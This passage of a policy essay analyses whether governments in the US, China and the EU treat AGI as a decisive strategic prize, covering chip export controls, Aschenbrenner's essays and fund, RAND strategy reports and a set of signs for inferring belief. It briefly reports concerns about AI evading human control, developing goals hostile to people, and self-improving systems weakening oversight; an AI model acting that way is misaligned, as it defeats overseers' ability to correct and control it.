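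In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan said that scaling laws had convinced him between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs. These laws are patterns in how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. He concluded that computing power was the key to AI. When he arrived at the White House in 2021, he had ideas, including some about cyber operations and competition with China, that he thought were sound but couldn't prove to anyone.

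People who think this way have a reason to control chips, and most officials in 2021 lacked that reason. They already accept one premise of the adviser's argument, that AI will keep improving as long as someone pays for the computers. But Buchanan did not say in that passage that the first country to reach AGI would win for good. He was speaking three years after the controls, when progress in AI had made his early ideas look right.

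According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry during 2021 and 2022 that China would reach AGI first. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that the goal of an AGI lead "reportedly" motivated the chip controls in part. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power until the United States reaches AGI. That is a sensible account of how the controls could help win such a race, but it is weak evidence of what officials wanted in 2022.

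According to the documents, people who expected more computing power to make AI much more capable helped design the export controls, but the government justified them on military grounds that didn't depend on AGI. The National Security Commission on AI had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, in a report that made no case for an AGI race. Safety-minded researchers and China hawks could therefore support the same rule for different reasons, without either group having to persuade the other.

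### The Biden White House after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. On this account, key members of the administration grew more worried about AGI, and slowing China by limiting its access to chips became a way of winning.

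The public evidence for this is thinner than the account suggests. Transformer relies partly on Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Their report shows that the officials were preoccupied with China, but not what they thought China might win. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. It listed the dangers of such models as helping people make weapons, enabling cyberattacks and evading human control, which are concerns more about safety than about winning a race.

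Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI, has come closest to stating the belief on record. In March 2025, after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security. This falls short of saying that rivals could never recover.

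Philanthropic money gave believers in AGI better access to officials. Open Philanthropy funded RAND and CSET, and it supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the organisation began an initiative in December 2023 on how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. Grants and fellowships are evidence of access, but not of what the recipients argued for, and some RAND researchers have opposed a race since 2023.

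*AI Arms Race 2.0*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that federal measures to speed up construction for AI and restrict China's access to chips paralleled lobbying by firms such as OpenAI. The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was the diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The rule is probably the best documentary evidence that Biden's officials put a very high value on keeping a lead, since a government that wanted everyone to adopt American AI would be unlikely to choose it.

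### Two essays in 2024

The best-known statement of the decisive-prize view is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays he published in June 2024, just after OpenAI fired him. *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*, in The Free Press, quotes his forecast that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade.

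His argument covered the steps that the adviser has to accept. Extrapolating from the growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, he judged AGI plausible by 2027. Automated researchers would then make years of progress in a single year, and superintelligence would follow. He compared the military effect of a one- or two-year lead to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with far newer weapons destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He predicted that China's leaders would eventually recognise the importance of AGI and try to win. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade.

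Aschenbrenner is hard to sort into one group. At OpenAI he had worked on keeping superintelligent AI under control, and he argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to do that properly. He was hawkish on China, and within months he was an investor. Readers in all four groups could find their own concerns in the essays.

Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024, so it reached at least one person close to the next president. Many people in Washington had read it by the end of that year, but its influence on officials' decisions can only be inferred.

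In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a milder version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, in which a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. They would use their military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that joined them.

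In a January 2025 essay about export controls, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make better AI systems. He presented this only as a possibility, but that was enough to support the case for a race between two states.

He too belongs to more than one group. He was uneasy about OpenAI and founded Anthropic with other researchers who were also uneasy about it. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded developer and competes with Chinese ones. Stricter chip controls would address his stated fears and also hold back some of his competitors, so his lobbying for them can't show which motive mattered more to him.

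### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which is separate from Schmidt's commission, in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 the USCC put AGI first in its annual recommendations, proposing that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to have the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

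It loosely defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes something like a competent colleague, but the second is close to superintelligence. The disagreement over an intelligence explosion is almost entirely about how long it would take to get from one to the other.

The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its chapter on emerging technologies compared the United States and China in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, which supports the claim that they compete in technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a journalist, went through the report that month and found nothing in it to support Helberg's statement. Aschenbrenner had only predicted that China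 would start to race, whereas Helberg said that it already was.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke looked for signs of a Chinese programme on that scale and found none. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project would need. Some Chinese companies, including Zhipu, say they want AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and share offering, a small fraction of what Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. A secret project could exist, but the commission didn't claim to have found one.

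Defence and China hawks with links to business promoted the idea here. Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration. The proposal resembles the government-led project that Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier, but no public document shows that the commissioners took it from him. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017. Congress did not create the programme in the year after the proposal.

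Not everyone who saw AGI as a decisive prize wanted a government project to win it. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by a safety researcher, a former Google chief and the head of a defence contractor, proposed a scheme of mutual sabotage partly as an alternative to such a project. It argued that a state openly trying to monopolise superintelligence would provoke its rivals to attack. Alexandr Wang, the contractor's head, had earlier told Congress that the winner would be whoever integrated AI into war-fighting fastest. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. By March he was writing about machines vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He may have changed his mind about the technology, or he may have found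 that the two audiences wanted different arguments.

### Officials who stopped believing, or never had

Trump's officials continued to describe AI as a race but largely stopped treating AGI as its goal. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race to achieve global dominance in AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said America would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's.

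Sacks also gave a reason in August 2025, when he wrote on X that people who feared a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were performing at similar levels. This is a good argument against the decisive prize itself for as long as the models stay close, because if several companies in two countries can match each other within months, none of them is about to dictate terms to the rest.

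The Trump administration accordingly withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before it took full effect. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and models together. In December Trump approved licences to sell China certain advanced chips that Biden's officials would have withheld. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) observes that their objections depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Without that premise, the sales look like ordinary trade with a rival, and refusing them gives Chinese chip makers a protected market.

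The business interests involved had changed along with the beliefs. Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had opposed stricter controls. Sacks had invested in AI companies, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against AI regulation. It was convenient for people with those connections to doubt AGI, as it was for Anthropic to believe in it.

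The change was also incomplete. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, treats the Action Plan as a strategy for a decisive race because the plan combines maximum speed with denying chips to Beijing. The plan did call for better enforcement of the remaining export controls. An official who wants American chips used everywhere and one who wants to keep the best ones from China could both have supported it.

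Washington had given up on an AI race before. The AI Now Institute recalls the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The machines didn't do what the programme had promised, and the fear faded along with the programme.

Scepticism in 2025 also rested partly on disappointment with AI progress, so it could easily reverse. Brookings wrote in February 2026 that progress had plateaued, but METR's findings at Anthropic that autumn suggest otherwise. Sacks' argument about companies bunching together would count against his own position if one company pulled away. The administration began to call AI "super intelligence" in 2026, but the new name alone doesn't show that its officials had changed their view of the prize.

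### The prize as an open question

Buchanan, who went to Johns Hopkins University after leaving the White House, wrote *The Bitter Struggle* (November 2026) with Tantum Collins, who also worked at the White House. According to the publisher's description, the book includes scenes from the Situation Room, where cabinet secretaries debated how to limit China's access to AI, and from briefings in which the heads of AI companies privately warned about their own products. If the book bears this out, company leaders told senior officials directly about both the prospect of very powerful AI and its dangers.

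According to the same publisher's description, whoever wields AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task will gain a power unlike any in history. But the description also qualifies this claim. It says the next few years "may decide the next few decades", not all of the future, and that democracies are failing to deploy what they invent. Buchanan similarly told ChinaTalk that America could lead in the best models and still lose a war if the Pentagon was slow to use them. He seems to hold much of the adviser's view of the prize and the minister's view of how countries benefit from technology.

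In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to make safety a priority. Aschenbrenner had already proposed the same plan. It works only if the leading country recognises when to slow down and its rival is far enough behind that slowing down feels safe.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says that national security circles see the race as a sprint to AGI, and recommends a marathon of diffusion instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race. They want the country to become resilient enough to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (September 2026),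 Mueller said that seeing the competition as winner-takes-all distracts governments from keeping it stable along the way.

The same month, RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments prepare. The strategy, called Freedom of Action, is to spend money now to keep options open, because nobody knows which policy will turn out to be right.

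RAND lists five uncertainties, one of which is whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is, and the United States thinks it can keep that advantage, acting alone may be sensible. If it isn't, perhaps because AI spreads too easily, no single country can dictate terms to the rest. The other four are how near the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether rivals can agree to hold back, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

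RAND describes seven possible strategies, and the choice among them depends on the combined answers to five questions, only one of which is whether the prize is real. American dominance, with other countries' AI suppressed, would require both an achievable advantage and a way to suppress rivals. If the advantage is real but humans can't coexist with the technology, dominance is worthless, and the better choices include a verified worldwide halt. A joint project that includes China makes sense if coexistence and cooperation are both possible.

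Clark thinks present American policy is mostly about accelerating AI, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes. The safeguards RAND proposes include tools to check whether countries are keeping an agreement, emergency plans and better information for decision-makers.

### A fund built on the thesis

Investors mostly heard about AGI from companies seeking their money, and those companies did not always present it as a decisive prize. According to reporting that the AI Now Institute cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a target that several rival companies could meet.

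Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague claims about transforming civilisation at some distant date can keep attracting money after individual products disappoint, because they are nearly impossible to check now. Venture capitalists are used to companies without profits and can tolerate that uncertainty for years. He calls this pattern "deep hype".

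Aschenbrenner's thesis is different because it gives dates. Soon after publishing the essays, he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion and says it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and that it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It also held stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic, and planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind.

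Outsiders can see only part of a fund's investments. Large American fund managers have to file a quarterly list of their US-listed shares and certain options, but the list leaves out short positions and stakes in private companies such as Anthropic.

The holdings seem odd at first for someone who expects one winner, because he could have put everything into the company most likely to build AGI. Suppose an investor can buy either a group of suppliers or one of five equally promising AI companies, and each dollar turns into the amounts below. The figures are invented.

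| What happens | Suppliers | One AI company |
|---|---|---|
| One company wins a race to AGI | $3 | $20 if it wins, nothing if it loses |
| AI spreads gradually | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Spending on AI collapses | $0.40 | $0.10 |

An investor who is sure that one of the five AI companies will win the race gets back $4 on average for each dollar she invests in one of them, but she has a four in five chance of losing everything. Suppliers return $3 whoever wins, because all five companies need chips and electricity. If the government takes over the winning company and pays shareholders only $5 for each dollar invested, the average return from an AI company falls to $1. Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in, so investing in suppliers is consistent with his forecast.

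The fund's portfolio is also consistent with the general-purpose view. An investor who rules out the race, and gives gradual spread a 70% chance and collapse 30%, still expects $1.17 from the suppliers. If she gives the race a 25% chance and keeps the other two in the same proportion, she expects about $1.63. Believing in the race would make her willing to pay nearly 40% more for the shares, but she would buy the same ones. The fund's gains in 2025 don't distinguish the two views either, since chip and power companies prosper whenever AI companies build, whatever the builders believe.

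A large stake in a single developer would be stronger evidence that the fund expects one company to win, but the size of its stake in Anthropic isn't public. Even a large stake would be ambiguous, since a company can be an excellent investment without beating its competitors.

Aschenbrenner's fund is too small to have driven the building boom. Its $1.5 billion is about 0.2% of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2026, and a fund that buys listed shares usually pays other shareholders rather than the company. But the fund gives him a stake in the policy he proposed, because a trillion-dollar programme of computing centres and power stations would send much of its money to the kinds of companies the fund invests in. He made the argument before he had the fund, so the fund can't explain why he made it, but his clients would now lose money if Washington and the AI companies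 decided he was wrong.

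## How to tell which belief a government holds

A government's statements about AI can fit either belief. A president who says that AI will decide the century might want trained nurses and cheap drones, or he might want to build superintelligence before anyone else does. Rival governments have to guess which he means. If they wrongly conclude that he is racing for a decisive prize, they have a reason to start racing too.

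### Three misleading terms

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) combines a word for "general" or "general-purpose" with the usual word for artificial intelligence, so it can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. An analyst's choice of translation therefore determines which of the two beliefs the Chinese author appears to hold.

Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that Beijing has changed how it uses the term translated as "Artificial General Intelligence". In 2017 readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, urges the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", and the next sentence uses a different term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models. Because the drafters treated these as separate lines of work, Qian concludes that readers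 can no longer safely assume the older term means general-purpose AI.

Even with the translation settled, Chinese speakers mean different things by AGI. 余 (2026), in the Sina Finance column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, uses the term for systems with the cognitive ability of human experts, which might arrive before 2030 and lead to superintelligence. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping, uses it for machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Shanghai also has an "AGI Bar", where people joke that it is "all about bubbles". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian cites the bar as an example of AGI as a business buzzword, and advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

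American officials created a similar problem in 2026, when the Trump administration began to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Specialists had long used the term for AI far more capable than the best humans, but the administration uses it for all AI, including a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". The remark expresses the decisive-prize view if SI has the specialists' meaning, but with the administration's meaning it repeats Trump's old slogan about winning AI under the new name.

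The confusion affects Americans too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving". The reporter who covered his post in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he wasn't using Trump's word for AI. A Chinese official reading a literal translation of a speech about "the SI race" might not have that explanation, and could conclude that Washington has officially set out to build superintelligence.

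Some documents mix the two beliefs so closely that they are hard to separate. One is *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from early 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. The think tank calls AGI "the next general purpose technology that will drive economies" and places it after mechanisation, electrification and digitisation, as Jeffrey Ding might. But most of its recommendations fit the belief that AGI is a decisive strategic prize. It wants several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, a computing cluster for AGI on a military base in the Washington area with a general in charge, and strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. It also wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems, and it raises the prospect of a century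 of American dominance.

The memo only partly reflects the decisive-prize view, though. Its attack options cover only systems an enemy has turned into weapons against the United States, such as autonomous cyberattack systems. The think tank also expects AGI to arrive in levels, with no single moment at which one country wins. People who expect AGI to be as widely useful as electricity can still want to guard it as the United States guarded the atomic bomb.

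The think tank judged China partly by stated aims, counting two Beijing institutes as national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, works on robots that learn by interacting with people. Its dean, Zhu Song-chun, regards emotions and language as the true embodiment of human intelligence. He may well want AGI, but his idea of it is very different from the automated AI researcher that American companies hope to build.

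### Six signs to look for

A sign helps distinguish the two beliefs only if governments with one belief are much more likely to show it than governments with the other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that a government sees AGI as a decisive prize. She guesses that 90% of governments with that belief would give speeches about winning the AI race, but that 70% of the others would too. Hearing such a speech should raise her estimate only to 30%.

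Now suppose she guesses that 40% of the believers would move their best AI researchers into a guarded state laboratory, but only 5% of the others would. Finding such a laboratory should raise her estimate from 25% to about 73%. Failing to find one should lower it only to about 17%, because most believers wouldn't have one either, or would have hidden it. These percentages are invented, but rare and burdensome actions are typically strong evidence when an analyst finds them and weak evidence when she doesn't.

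A government's sacrifices help show which belief it holds, because the two beliefs justify different sacrifices. If a government takes chips away from banks and hospitals to give one project the largest possible cluster, it loses benefits it could have had this year. The minister, who sees AI as a general-purpose technology, would never accept that trade. The adviser would, because he thinks the project could win a decisive strategic advantage.

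Secrecy has a similar drawback. Firms learn to use a technology by hiring one another's engineers and reading one another's papers, so security clearances and travel bans slow adoption. The minister would want only as much secrecy as companies need to protect their products. The adviser would accept slower adoption in exchange for a longer lead, and would want the model weights guarded even if the companies objected.

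One way to tell which belief a government holds is to compare what it spends on training the most capable models with what it spends on getting people to use existing models. The total is weak evidence, since a government could spend heavily under either belief. Private spending complicates the comparison, because a government whose companies already pay for frontier training might spend its own money on adoption whatever it believed.

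A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology has reason to sell chips and models abroad, because the sales bring in revenue and make other countries dependent on its suppliers. If it sees AGI as a decisive strategic prize, it will worry that each good chip sold to a rival shortens its lead. Refusing a sale is therefore the strongest evidence of the second belief when the buyer is eager and the government's own companies are pressing for permission to sell.

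Plans to sabotage a rival's AGI project, or to attack it before it succeeds, would be the strongest sign that a government sees AGI as a decisive strategic prize, since only a very large prize could justify the risk of war. But governments hide such plans, and their armed forces also plan for wars that nobody expects to fight.

Statements about the fear of coming second help identify which belief a government holds only if the speaker also says whether the country could recover.

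| Sign | If AI is a general-purpose technology | If AGI is a decisive prize | Other reasons for the second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of computing power | Many firms, hospitals and universities get chips | The state directs most of the best chips to one or a few projects | Chips are scarce, or the state plans most things |
| Secrecy around leading laboratories | Companies protect their own products | The state guards model weights, vets staff and limits travel and publication | Fear of criminals, or of misuse of ordinary AI |
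| Public money | Mostly training, data, grants and purchases for users | Mostly clusters and power stations for frontier training | Private companies won't pay for training |
| Sales abroad | The state promotes exports of chips and models | The state refuses sales to rivals, even at a high cost | A wish to weaken a rival's armed forces generally |
| Sabotage or pre-emption | No reason to attack a rival's AI project | Plans to stop a rival's project before it succeeds | Routine military planning, or a response to cyberattacks |
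| Fear of coming second | Lost income, or dependence that the country can reduce later | A loss from which the country cannot recover | Rhetoric for a budget debate |

The six signs aren't independent evidence, because ordinary hostility can produce several of them together. During the Cold War the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet bloc many kinds of computers and machine tools. They wanted to keep a general military lead, and didn't think any one machine would win the contest.

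### China: adoption above, AGI below

China's leaders mostly act as though AI is a general-purpose technology. Their AI+ Initiative sets targets for getting AI into industry and public services, and Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article that draws on Newsweek, reports that they plan to integrate AI throughout society by 2035. The Five-Year Plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the plan's clause on AGI uses the word "explore", which governments use for things they haven't committed to. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("pilled" is slang for fully converted to an idea).

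Beijing's behaviour over chips points the same way. It has not centralised the country's computing power, according to Transformer, and it seems in no hurry to buy American chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia AI chip that China can buy under licence. He thinks China prefers to build up its own chip industry, which he believes is many years behind. A government that expected somebody to win a decisive prize in two or three years would probably buy every useful chip it could get, because a domestic industry that took ten years to catch up would be too late.

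The missing orders could have other explanations. Beijing may fear that Washington will cut off the supply again, and Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad. Bessent also has an interest in telling Americans that few chips are going to China.

Chinese AI companies sound more like the adviser. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that achieving AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would not stop there. According to ChinaTalk (2025), this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. A year later researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. At the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and at the last it keeps refining the methods of improvement. The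 researchers gave no timetable, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* notes, and expected progress to be easier in software than in robotics.

The AI company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said in September 2026 that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or roughly $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Its co-founder Tang Jie calls self-improvement a critical route to AGI and has warned that it could make human oversight harder, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

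The line between companies and the state is blurry in China, and this is the best argument against the reassuring reading. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ Initiative creatively to justify AGI research. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, says one of its systems discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. It described the work in terms of the state's adoption targets and didn't call it recursive self-improvement. Counting all AI+ money as spending on adoption would miss such research.

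Scientists' ideas also reach the government. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, which includes robots and cooperating groups of AI agents, closely follows what Chinese scientists had been saying about the road to AGI. On this reading, Beijing's present calm is temporary, and a few more briefings like Zheng's could end it.

Many of these scientists think that AGI needs a body. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes a loop in which a model predicts what will happen in the physical world, acts through "hands and feet", and learns from the result. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) also find in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring AI with a physical form as a route to AGI. A loop that runs through factories and robots is much slower than one that runs through code, so people who expect AGI to depend on the slower loop have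 less reason to think that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

That theory of intelligence may be partly a result of China's shortage of chips. China is badly placed if AGI depends mainly on computing power but well placed if it depends on robots and factories, so Chinese companies have good reason to prefer the second theory. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent, named production capacity, especially for lithography machines, as a main bottleneck at a Beijing meeting in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he also says that Chinese researchers tend to choose safer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. A country in that position might act much the same whether or not its leaders believed in a decisive prize. Chinese behaviour would be more informative if the shortage eased and Beijing had to choose between one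 enormous cluster and a thousand ordinary ones.

Openness is a particularly poor guide to what a follower believes. Chinese companies give away many of their models, which could mean that they expect no decisive prize or that they fear a rival will win one. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, defended open release out of the second fear in a blog post of September 2026. He asked what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI "forever", and compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. His post was still online several days later and had sympathetic coverage in state-owned media, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

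If a country is behind and thinks the leader might gain a permanent advantage, giving its models to everyone is a sensible way to prevent that. A leader with the same belief would restrict access to its models. The sales row of the table is therefore a much better test of belief for the United States than for China.

### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view along with several doubts, including that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather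 than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for China to slow down.

Translation also makes the journal's meaning harder to determine. The journal used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst", as in a burst of growth. An editor who wanted I. J. Good's idea could have used 智能爆炸, which contains the word for a literal explosion. The Sina Finance column uses that term for automated researchers who compress ten years of progress into one or less. But the journal describes a burst that threatens human survival, so it clearly means more than strong growth in the software industry.

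Even on the strongest reading, the article is weak evidence of the decisive-prize view, because the adviser assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it, and the *Qiushi* warning contradicts that assumption. The warning is closer to what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine.

Two months earlier, in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had set out different priorities. His essay listed six main risks from AI and put the security of the regime first, according to Vesti.bg. He worried that hostile forces would use foreign models to spread harmful messages, attack infrastructure and gather sensitive data. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the Straits Times, concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI could help people tear society apart.

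Chen also treated foreign limits on technology exports as a danger, and Vesti.bg describes the essay as the first public account by so senior an intelligence official of the security risks of falling behind in AI. The essay does show a fear of coming second, but most of the dangers he lists are things foreigners could do to China with present-day tools, a concern the minister would recognise as a fear of dependence.

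Chen's statements and the *Qiushi* article could both be sincere. Chen runs a security service, and *Qiushi* publishes theory. The article also appeared three days before Xi met Trump, so its editors may have been preparing readers for talks on AI safety. If Chinese leaders have adopted the article's view, later planning documents should include difficult commitments, such as limiting self-improving systems in ways Z.ai would rather avoid.

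### The United States: a race with an unstated prize

American officials talk about winning more than officials elsewhere, but seldom say what the winner gets. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run it. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

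Clayton's remark sounds like the adviser's, particularly coming from an intelligence chief. But a high risk could mean a high chance of a tolerable loss or a small chance of ruin. Clayton didn't say what a country would be first at, or whether a country that came second could catch up. The chief executive of a car company might say the same about electric vehicles.

The Force's membership and instructions suggest that its purpose is broader than winning AGI. According to Cybernews, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, the head of the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The members are to deal with AI companies, consumers and religious groups, and review how the government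 learns of breaches and other AI incidents. They also have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play, which a government already set on winning a decisive prize wouldn't need to ask.

If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Going by the table, a recommendation that the state guard model weights or direct the companies' computing power would suggest the decisive-prize view, while one to fund agencies' adoption of AI would suggest the general-purpose-technology view. Under its charter, the Force is to propose improvements to the government's response using existing legal powers, so the report is unlikely to recommend anything like a Manhattan Project.

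The White House has also left control of the leading laboratories with their owners. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump said the firms had agreed to "self-police", according to Associated Press. An administration that thought these companies were building a world-dominating weapon would probably not ask them to police themselves. Someone who sees AGI as a decisive prize could reply that the best companies are already American, already racing and already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so the government can win by leaving them alone. The absence of a state project is therefore weaker evidence of what the United States government believes than it would be for a country whose companies were behind.

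Export policy is mixed. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Yet the H200 remained on sale under licence. The adviser would think it reckless to sell a rival even the second-best chip, while Nvidia and the minister would rather sell the best one. The compromise is consistent with wanting to stay ahead in a long competition, but it could also be a bargain among officials who disagree. After spying allegations connected with Nvidia, Bessent acknowledged that he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, differed over chip restrictions, but he played down the differences.

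Bessent has given the clearest reason for wanting a lead. He regards Chinese models as dangerous because people use them in cyberattacks, and says the best defence is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". By this reasoning, the United States needs better models each year to stop that year's attacks, so it has to stay ahead indefinitely. His reason would justify a good deal of haste, but it doesn't require superintelligence or a permanent victory.

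Other signs are closer to the minister's priorities. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", which suggests he was thinking of AI as an industry. Frudd reports both remarks alongside "whoever wins SI wins". Trump may believe both that AI is a vast industry and that one country will win it for good, and his slogans don't show how much weight he gives to each belief.

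### The European Union: belief in AGI without a race

European leaders have made some of the plainest official statements that AGI is near. At a budget conference in 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to come close to human reasoning only around 2050. She said the EU now expected this "already next year". In its AI Continent Action Plan of the same year, the Commission anticipated that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI, which it described as matching human capabilities on highly complex and diverse tasks.

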